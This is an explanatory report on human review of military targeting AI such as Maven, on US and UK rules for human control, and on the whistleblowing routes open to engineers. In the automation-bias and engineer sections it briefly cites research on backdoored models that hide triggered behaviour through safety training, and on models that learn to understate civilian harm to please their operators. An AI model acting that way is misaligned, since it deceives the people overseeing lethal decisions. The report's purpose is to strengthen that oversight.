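# Human-in-the-loop safeguards and whistleblowing channels for engineers in national-security AI

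## What human review and whistleblowing are each meant to catch

Human review and whistleblowing are two safeguards on the artificial intelligence that defence and intelligence agencies use. In human review, a person checks or approves a system's output before it takes effect. For example, an analyst confirms that the object in a drone video is a tank, or a commander approves a strike. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing from inside the organisation where it happens. An engineer might tell an inspector general (the office inside a US department or agency that investigates waste, abuse and retaliation) that a contractor falsified a test. The law protects some of these reports, called protected disclosures, against reprisals such as dismissal, demotion or the loss of a security clearance. A report qualifies only if both its content and its recipient meet the conditions of the statute.

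### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI classify systems by where a person stands in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person starts or approves it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to a target that an operator has picked.

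With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship, can work this way. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists it among weapons that can, under defined conditions, fire without anyone pulling the trigger for each shot. The crew can still order it to hold fire. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running. A common example is the original Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it.

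US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that this definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. It covers the Phalanx in its automatic mode and the Harpy, but not fire-and-forget missiles.

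These terms are easily confused. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, quotes the US Navy's manual for the F/A-18 fighter on catapult launches, when pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer is less likely to crash the aircraft. The manual tells the pilot to "attempt to remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely, which in the terms above is on the loop. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. That seems right about the label by itself, but the label is more useful when it refers to a particular action, because the same software may need permission for one step and none for the next.

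The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, the new text describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That change would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but that statement doesn't specify which decisions count as critical.

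### Decision support and Maven Smart System

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks it or recommends options, and leaves the action to people. Because it doesn't fire weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a hypothetical case. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for options that use only the forces already in position. Those forces carry a munition with a larger blast radius, so the software revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the extra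 risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every decision, but they choose from targets and strike options that the software produced.

Maven Smart System is the main American example. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir leads its development. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines many intelligence feeds. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, compares the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Users can also ask questions in ordinary language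 through a large language model, so far Anthropic's Claude. Palantir says, in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports officials' figures of about 50,000 Maven users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. One of those officials said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. CSIS holds that the system speeds up targeting without a loss of analytical rigour. In one exercise series, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war with more than 2,000. But CSIS's figures measure speed and staffing, not how many wrong targets got through.

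### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It need not come from laziness. When a tool has been right two hundred times in a row, its user has a fairly good reason to stop checking, and the next output looks just like the others even if it is wrong.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong direction. On a system like Maven, an analyst might make the first error by never looking at the corner of the video where the software drew no box, and the second by confirming a box around the wrong truck. In the paper's plainest example, which involves no AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post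 Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run its local branches. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft than that the software was wrong. Distrusting a machine that happens to be right can also do harm.

Kahn's later essay concludes that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. She recommends better training, testing and doctrine because she thinks the main danger lies in how people use the machine, and she considers it a myth that the danger lies in the technology. Rosen and Anderson-Samways agree about automation bias but also list faults in the models themselves. An enemy might corrupt the training data, or a model might learn to give low estimates of civilian harm because its operators prefer them. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways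 claim only that they could plausibly affect military systems. Better-prepared reviewers will catch most of what matters if Kahn is right, but if the other two are right, some errors will look sound even to an excellent reviewer, and somebody else will have to find them.

### The engineers

That person is usually someone who builds, tests or maintains the software. These people fall into five groups, and Maven shows how closely the groups work together.

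- Civil servants run the programmes and do some of the technical work. On Maven they have sat in the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was responsible for producing computer-vision models, and in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.
- Uniformed personnel work beside them. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, was a Marine colonel.
- Employees of defence contractors, Palantir's among them, do much of the engineering.
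- Employees of intelligence contractors do similar work under contract to an intelligence agency.
- Staff of commercial AI companies build general-purpose models that now run on classified networks. CSIS says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models there, and that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since reached agreements to do the same.

No single American statute protects all five against reprisal. One law covers most civil servants, another covers the armed forces, and a third covers employees of defence contractors, while intelligence work has its own rules. The results can look arbitrary. The general civil-service law excludes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency but covers civilian staff in the Chief Digital and AI Office. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered oversight of Maven to move from the agency to the office. If a civil servant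 in each place found the same fault in the same model, they would have to look to different laws for protection.

Staff of commercial AI companies are the group for whom it is hardest to tell which whistleblower law applies. The contractor statute may cover them if their employer holds a Pentagon contract or subcontract and their concern relates to it. An engineer who helped train a general-purpose model and learned from the news that it runs inside Maven may struggle to show that their concern relates to such a contract, and may then have only state law to rely on.

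### What each of them can see

A reviewer sees one output at a time, such as a bounding box with its confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm, and so is well placed to catch a one-off mistake. The reviewer may know that trucks of this type carry flour to a particular village, a fact no test set would contain. The reviewer can also stop a strike by refusing it, whereas a report to an inspector general may take months to have any effect.

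A reviewer who checks individual outputs is poorly placed to notice a pattern of errors. In a hypothetical case, a model mislabels 2 vehicles in 100 before an update and 6 in 100 after it. A reviewer checks 50 labels a shift and is assumed to catch every error. She would find three or more errors in about one shift in thirteen with the old version, and fewer than three in about four shifts out of ten with the new one. She would therefore need several shifts to be sure that anything had changed. An engineer who runs both versions on the same 5,000 labelled images would see errors rise from about 100 to about 300, and would know by the end of the day.

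A missing check is even harder for the reviewer to notice. Suppose the old version of the software drew no box when the image was too blurred, and someone removed that check to make the software faster. The reviewer now gets more boxes, but she can't tell which ones the old version would not have drawn. The engineer can see the change in the code, and perhaps who approved it.

Pentagon rules require teams to produce some of this evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* summarises an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and makes developers fully accountable for code they produce with AI. The instruction also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they used. An engineer on such a project can tell when a team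 has skipped a step, but an analyst using Maven almost certainly cannot.

Engineers can also see whether the human review is real. If the system logs how long each approval takes, and most take two seconds, whoever maintains those logs has evidence that the review is cursory, which the official assurance about a human in the loop leaves out. This may be the most useful thing an engineer could report, because outsiders have few other ways to check.

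Engineers can also miss problems, because those who build the software may lack the clearance to learn how a unit uses it or what was hit. Testing has limits as well. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears, and that keep the triggered behaviour despite standard safety measures. Such a fault could get past both the engineer and the reviewer.

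Some uses of AI are lawful, work as their designers intended and still seem wrong to the people involved. In these cases a reviewer has no error to reject and an engineer has no breach to report. American whistleblower statutes broadly cover violations of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuses of authority and specific dangers to the public, but not disagreements with policy. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, so an engineer who objects to them only because they believe no machine should choose whom to kill has nothing to disclose. The Google employees whose protests led the company to leave Project Maven in 2018 objected to its building military AI at all. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was over a contract clause that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, and whistleblower statutes barely apply to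 uses that everyone agrees are lawful.

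## Finding out what human control the rules require

An engineer who thinks a system gives people too little control needs to know how much control the rules require. The United States has no single rule on human control of military AI. One Pentagon directive covers weapons, looser principles and memos cover AI in general, and targeting doctrine guides the commanders who choose what to strike. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and five days later a Senate committee finished a bill that would write parts of the directive into law. These texts differ in force as well as wording, so an engineer who cites the wrong one may well be told that it is only guidance.

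### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Semi-autonomous systems, such as fire-and-forget missiles, engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

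The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the directive's 2012 version, points out that the words "human in the loop" never appear in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision kept the requirement for human judgment. In a 2018 working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. People can exercise their judgment when they decide how, when and where to use the weapon. For example, a commander might establish that the only radars in an area belong to the enemy, then launch a munition like the Harpy to search it. On the American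 reading, that decision may be enough judgment, even though nobody approves the particular radar that the munition hits.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the term "appropriate" also lacks a clear definition. An engineer who reports only that a weapon allows too little human judgment is therefore offering an opinion, and the officials who approved the weapon can simply disagree.

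The requirement also concerns what the design allows people to do, which may differ from what they actually do. If a console shows the operator clear video of each target and waits as long as necessary for an answer, the design may still comply even if operators approve everything within two seconds. An engineer's evidence of such quick approvals fits better under another paragraph of the directive, which requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But if the console fires unless the operator objects within two seconds, the engineer has a complaint about the design itself.

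Several of the directive's other requirements are easier to check against code or test records:

- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off.
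- The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
- Teams must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test changes that they make after the initial operational tests.

A report that the autonomous mode stays on after the operator selects "off" is much harder to dismiss than a report about inadequate judgment.

Any AI in the weapon must also follow the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" matters most for human control because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

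The directive applies to the Pentagon's own organisations, such as the military departments, combatant commands and defence agencies, and does not list companies. Its requirements reach a contractor's engineers mainly through the contract, so they need the specification and the test plan as well as the directive. If the specification lists an "off" function and the system lacks one, that is a breach of contract regardless of how anyone interprets "appropriate".

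### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior Pentagon officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the research under secretary.

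Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel targets (objects rather than people);
- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets;
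- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The Phalanx gun fits the exemption for defending crewed ships when it shoots at incoming missiles. A gun that guarded a base by picking out and shooting people would not fit, because the exemption covers only materiel targets. A new munition of the Harpy type would also need the review, because it goes out to find targets. Exempt weapons must still meet the human-judgment requirement and the testing rules. A manager who answers a concern about testing with "we're exempt" has probably missed this.

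Engineers are best placed to notice when an approved weapon has changed enough to need a new review. The directive requires one if the algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. Suppose the three officials approved a munition that attacks air-defence radars, and a later software release lets it attack trucks as well. The programme office may see a routine update because the airframe and warhead are the same, but the engineer who added the truck class knows that the target set has changed and when it changed.

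However, a missing review does not prove a breach. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that designated officials can waive the review in some circumstances, including "urgent military need", and counts this among the loopholes that survived from the 2012 version. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. That statement is old, and outsiders can't easily tell whether every weapon until then was exempt or nobody had proposed one that needed review.

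The 2023 revision made the process easier to follow. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a full-page flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs review, but still forbids no type of weapon. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, has published an annotated copy. Under the directive, the acquisition office is also to make programmes document any decision that a weapon is exempt from review, ideally before development and again before fielding. An engineer who can't find a review can therefore ask for the exemption document or the waiver, and has a much stronger concern if nobody can produce either.

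### Why decision-support software mostly falls outside

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems, such as Maven Smart System, along with unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines. Whether the directive applies to a model therefore depends on where the model runs. The directive expressly covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection, so it applies to a vehicle-recognition model that selects targets inside one. It does not apply to the same model when it draws boxes on an analyst's screen. In a typical strike, the software might propose a truck, an analyst might approve it in a few seconds and a missile might then fly to it. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. The directive places a general duty of care on whoever authorises the strike, but it does not specify how well that person must choose or how much the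 software may influence the choice. Given how much targeting work now runs through Maven, this seems the largest gap in the American rules.

Decision-support tools must follow the law in force, and the Pentagon's recent rule on human approval of AI-written changes to safety-critical code can apply to them. The department's general standards for responsible AI also apply, but they are weaker than a directive. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of AI projects at the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, and not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 makes the five ethical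 principles part of the requirements for weapons, but an engineer working on a tool like Maven has to rely on the principles and the memo themselves.

Her office surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon was building. They included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across the department, and some were at an early stage, but the reports came from the officials closest to the work. As of February 2026, the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

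An engineer on a decision-support project can therefore use the tenets to show what the Pentagon considers proper practice, but they are often weak evidence that anyone has broken a rule. The project's own requirements, test plan and monitoring plan usually provide stronger evidence of a violation.

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

The president's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the secretary of defense (whom the administration calls the secretary of war) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. It also requires a review of the directive every year after that.

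No updated directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it. An engineer can still quote the January 2023 version with confidence after checking the Pentagon's online list of directives for a later one.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about how much should or will change. The law firm Crowell (2026) thinks the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update to the definitions. The memorandum is compatible with either view. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and fits the policies in its second section, two of which concern human control.

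The memorandum's assurance section requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and compliant with law and policy. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. A human on the loop could meet that standard without approving anything beforehand. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment," but it doesn't require the Pentagon to drop the phrase either. Controllability will be an additional requirement if the updated directive keeps the old wording. If the new text relies on controllability alone, an engineer will have less to cite when a designer removes an approval step.

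The other relevant policy, accountability, is narrower than its name suggests. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for ensuring that national security agencies do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and that they respect Americans' civil liberties and privacy. The policy does not list civilian deaths in a foreign strike. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That is harsh, but the accountability passage does rely largely on laws that already bound the agencies, so an engineer who found unlawful surveillance would do better to cite the surveillance law itself.

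For decision-support software, another order in the memorandum may matter more than the update to the weapons directive. It gave officials 90 days to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which include many military and intelligence networks. The policy is supposed to follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules require human oversight of high-impact AI. A similar requirement on classified networks could finally give engineers on tools like Maven a binding rule on human oversight. This policy does not appear to be public either, and a separate annex to the memorandum is classified.

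The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The 2024 framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum had prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others, so older training slides may cite protections that no longer apply. NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, but it binds the officials to whom the president addressed it. Some of its terms also affect suppliers, and agencies can end the contracts of suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies.

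### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine covers how commanders decide what to hit, with or without AI, a subject that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Bloomberg News read the revised text, which is unclassified but not public. The newest public version dates from 2018.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders are accountable for compliance with the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

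This gives an engineer rather little to cite. A chapter about future systems doesn't authorise anything today, and a warning about over-reliance doesn't define how much is too much. American joint doctrine is authoritative, but commanders can generally depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require them to. The warning is still useful evidence. If a programme manager proposes removing the analyst's confirmation step because the model is usually right, the engineer can reply that Pentagon doctrine treats such reliance as a risk.

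A Pentagon official was more categorical in answering Bloomberg, saying that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present, so both can be right. An engineer who found a weapon selecting targets by itself would have reason to doubt the official's assurance, but wouldn't have shown a breach of the rules, because Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons if they meet its requirements.

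### The Senate committee's bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a more exact standard in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Its draft repeats the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as the Arms Control Association reports, adds to it a list of features that systems must have:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end the operation;
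- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

An engineer could check most of these in an afternoon, such as whether a target-selection log exists, but competent people could disagree at length about whether judgment was appropriate. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning that use in a separate bill.

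The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to ensure that covered systems work as expected, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Even good criteria won't help much if the cut leaves the office with too few testers to apply them.

None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but a vote to open debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. After Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint version, which could keep, weaken or drop the AI provisions. If Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work starts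 again under Democratic chairs. Senator Jack Reed, who introduced much of the AI language with Senator Chris Coons, is in line to lead the Senate committee, so the language may well return. Until Congress passes it, an engineer can use the list as a design checklist but can't call a missing feature a violation of it.

### The British policy and its named officers

The British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry's work, from weapons to office software, whereas the main American directive focuses on weapons. It would therefore apply to a British counterpart to Maven. The first part of the publication is a directive that staff must follow.

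It puts into practice the ethical principles that the ministry set out in 2022. One of them calls for clear human responsibility for an AI system and for defined means of human control throughout its life. An engineer on any project can therefore ask where the team has written down how people control the system, and whether the system still works that way. On weapons, the ministry says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

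The clearest difference is who answers for the policy. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it applies the policy, so an engineer who is unsure what a project requires can ask a named person. The American directive names the very senior officials who approve certain weapons, but it gives engineers on decision-support tools no equivalent contact.

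The named officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and may be reluctant to delay it. The publication is also internal policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so it binds a supplier only as far as the contract incorporates it. Still, a written answer from the officer would settle many doubts early, and an engineer who later had to report a breach could use it to show that the officer knew of the requirement.

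### What an engineer could point to

The table is current as of early December 2026. How far each text applies to a contractor's work depends on the contract.

| Source | Binding force | Systems covered | What an engineer could point to as violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense | Binding policy inside the Pentagon; officials can waive the senior review | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; not decision-support software | A required review that never took place, a changed target set without new approval, untested changes, an "off" control that does not work |
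| Ethical principles of 2020 and the tenets memo of 2021 | Part of the requirements for weapons, through the directive; otherwise closer to guidance | Pentagon AI generally | No means of deactivating a system, no plan to monitor it after deployment |
| NSPM-11, White House | A presidential order to officials that nobody can enforce in court | AI across national security agencies | A system that people cannot monitor or correct, unlawful surveillance |
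| Targeting doctrine of April 2026, as read by Bloomberg News | Authoritative guidance from which commanders can depart | Targeting, including AI that supports it | Reliance on AI output without human oversight, though the text sets no threshold |
| Senate committee's 2027 defence bill, as described by the Arms Control Association | None unless Congress enacts it | Autonomous weapons and military AI, as a final law defines them | Nothing yet; if enacted, missing target-selection records or no way to intervene |
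| JSP 936, UK Ministry of Defence | Mandatory internal policy; suppliers only through contracts | AI across the ministry, including decision support | No clear human responsibility, no defined means of human control |

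## Designing the point where a person decides

The rules on human control leave most of the details to whoever builds the system. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify whether an analyst should see a photograph before she sees the system's assessment of it, or what the software should do if she is away from her desk. Teams settle these questions in requirements documents and interface reviews, and sometimes a programmer settles one alone by choosing a default.

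### Which action needs approval

A system like Maven takes many actions before a strike, such as drawing a box around a truck, adding the truck to a list, ranking the list and matching the truck with a missile. A designer has to decide which of these the software may do alone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts with the earlier question of whether AI should be used in this part of the decision at all, since some uses are too risky with present technology.

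Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. An early check can catch a mislabelled truck before anyone plans a strike on it. But each check takes time, and a reviewer who has seen the same truck confirmed four times may stop checking carefully. If the team asks for approval only of the strike itself, reviewers can spend longer on it, but no earlier review will have caught any mistakes.

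*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve individual cases above a certain value, or those that affect vulnerable people, and monitor the rest. For targeting, that could mean individual approval of any strike near homes and monitoring of the boxes on the video. This seems the best default, as long as the sorting doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. If the model's estimate of civilian harm determines which strikes need individual approval, an estimate that is far too low also exempts the strike from that approval. The distance to the nearest building on a separately maintained map would be a safer trigger.

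AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own, make the choice harder. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a statement carried by NDTV that the department was building a network of such agents for commanders. An agent may take hundreds of small steps, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers it impossible to approve each one. Designers often have agents ask their users for permission along the way, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between using a system and overseeing it. It can also let the agent decide when to ask. A team can avoid that by putting the check outside the agent. For example, the service that transmits strike orders can reject any order without a named person's approval.

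### What the reviewer sees

Suppose an analyst's screen shows only a box, the word "tank" and a confidence of 94%. She can only trust the label or distrust it. To check it, she needs at least the image without the box, earlier images of the same place and the reports behind the recommendation.

A person can better judge a system's recommendation with evidence that the system didn't use. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that operators under extreme time pressure can't reliably override a system when they have no more information than it does. The Bloomberg story that NDTV published mentions a simple remedy, which is to have software check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person. For example, the software could flag a clinic listed at the coordinates of a supposed barracks.

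Designers also choose when to show the machine's conclusion. Showing it first is faster and draws the analyst's attention to things she might have missed. But *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which algorithmic outputs changed how people weighed the evidence, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Designers can instead have the analyst record her own judgment before the software shows its answer. That takes longer and will annoy people who do it all day, so it probably makes sense for strikes near civilians but not for every box.

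In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' hypothetical system, each target comes with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. That is a reasonable minimum, but "94%" alone doesn't show whether the model is right 94 times in 100 when it gives that score, or whether this was tested on similar images. Words such as "high" avoid false precision but hide the difference between 75% and 95%. A better display might show the score alongside how often the model was right at that score in testing.

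Three reports that all repeat one intercepted phone call should count as one source, and an old image should carry its date. Missing data needs its own symbol, because a gap in the population database could otherwise appear as an estimate of zero civilians. Coordinates can be precise to the metre and still be for the wrong building, yet War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* warns that generative models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which encourages operators to defer to them.

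### How much time the reviewer gets

Some decisions have a deadline, such as when a missile is approaching a ship. For most targets on a list, staff hours limit the time available for each decision, and a manager can calculate that limit in advance.

If six reviewers each work ten hours without breaks, they have 60 hours to check 300 recommendations, or 12 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, they can properly check only 240 of them.

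Suppose that 10% of the recommendations, or 30, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 6 through, and reviewers who catch 30% let 21 through. If neither group rejects any sound recommendations, the first approves 276 of the 300 (92%) and the second approves 291 (97%). A manager who looked only at those approval rates could easily miss that the second group lets through 3.5 times as many errors, and might even prefer that group because it approves more.

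The team has several ways to deal with the shortfall. The table assumes that a full 15-minute check catches 80% of errors.

| What the team does | Wrong recommendations approved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checks all 300 for 12 minutes each | 6 if reviewers still catch 80%, 21 if they catch 30% | Nobody knows the catch rate without measuring it |
| Checks 240 fully and holds 60 | About 5 | About 54 sound recommendations wait |
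| Checks 240 fully and approves 60 unchecked | About 11 | Sixty approvals involve no review |
| Adds two reviewers and checks all 300 fully | 6 | Two more trained people |

Rushing through all 300 recommendations lets fewer errors through than approving 60 of them unchecked, if reviewers still catch more than 64% of errors. Holding 60 lets the fewest errors through, but one of those held may correctly identify a rocket launcher that fires the next morning. The commander should make this choice before the queue builds up, because otherwise tired reviewers will make it by speeding up.

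According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and Project Maven claims to have since reached 5,000 in a day. If each review took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would require 25 reviewers on ten-hour shifts, and 5,000 would require 125. A large military could find that many people. But the exercise cell that matched a far larger one from the Iraq war had only about 20 people. They could check 800 targets in ten hours if they did nothing else. Some of the staff savings that make these systems attractive may come from cutting the hours needed for review.

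### Refusal, silence and the log

If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form, tired reviewers will approve more than they should. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped so often with poorly explained errors that operators got used to pressing P to proceed, and some did so during real malfunctions that gave patients overdoses.

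Asking for a reason with every refusal gives engineers data for fixing the model, but it discourages refusals if approvals need no reason. The simplest remedy is to require a reason for both decisions, chosen from a short list. Making approval harder than refusal may be justified when nobody can undo a mistaken strike. On a ship under missile attack, a wrong refusal may kill the crew, so the same design would be a mistake. Reviewers also need a third button for "not enough evidence", which sends the recommendation back without making them say it is wrong.

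When a reviewer refuses a target, the refusal should stay on the target's record. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, and refused targets go back into the queue unmarked. If a wrong target can go before up to three reviewers, there is about an even chance that one of them will approve it.

The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers. It can let the request expire, pass it to another person or go ahead. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction between a person whose contribution is necessary for any output and a person who can only correct what the system would do anyway. If the system goes ahead after 30 seconds of silence, the person is the second kind, "on the loop", even if the button is labelled "approve". Going ahead makes sense when missiles are approaching a ship and waiting could sink it. For a strike on a parked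 truck, the request should expire or go to someone else. A tester can find out which rule applies by leaving a request unanswered, and should repeat the test with the network cable unplugged.

The log should contain enough to reconstruct the decision: the model's version and output, the evidence on the screen, the items the reviewer opened, the time taken, the decision and who made it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve the system's written reasoning in a form people can read. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for a record of actions, because a record of predictions doesn't show what the agent did. The log should also include the outcome, such as what the missile hit, so that the team can count mistakes as well as approvals.

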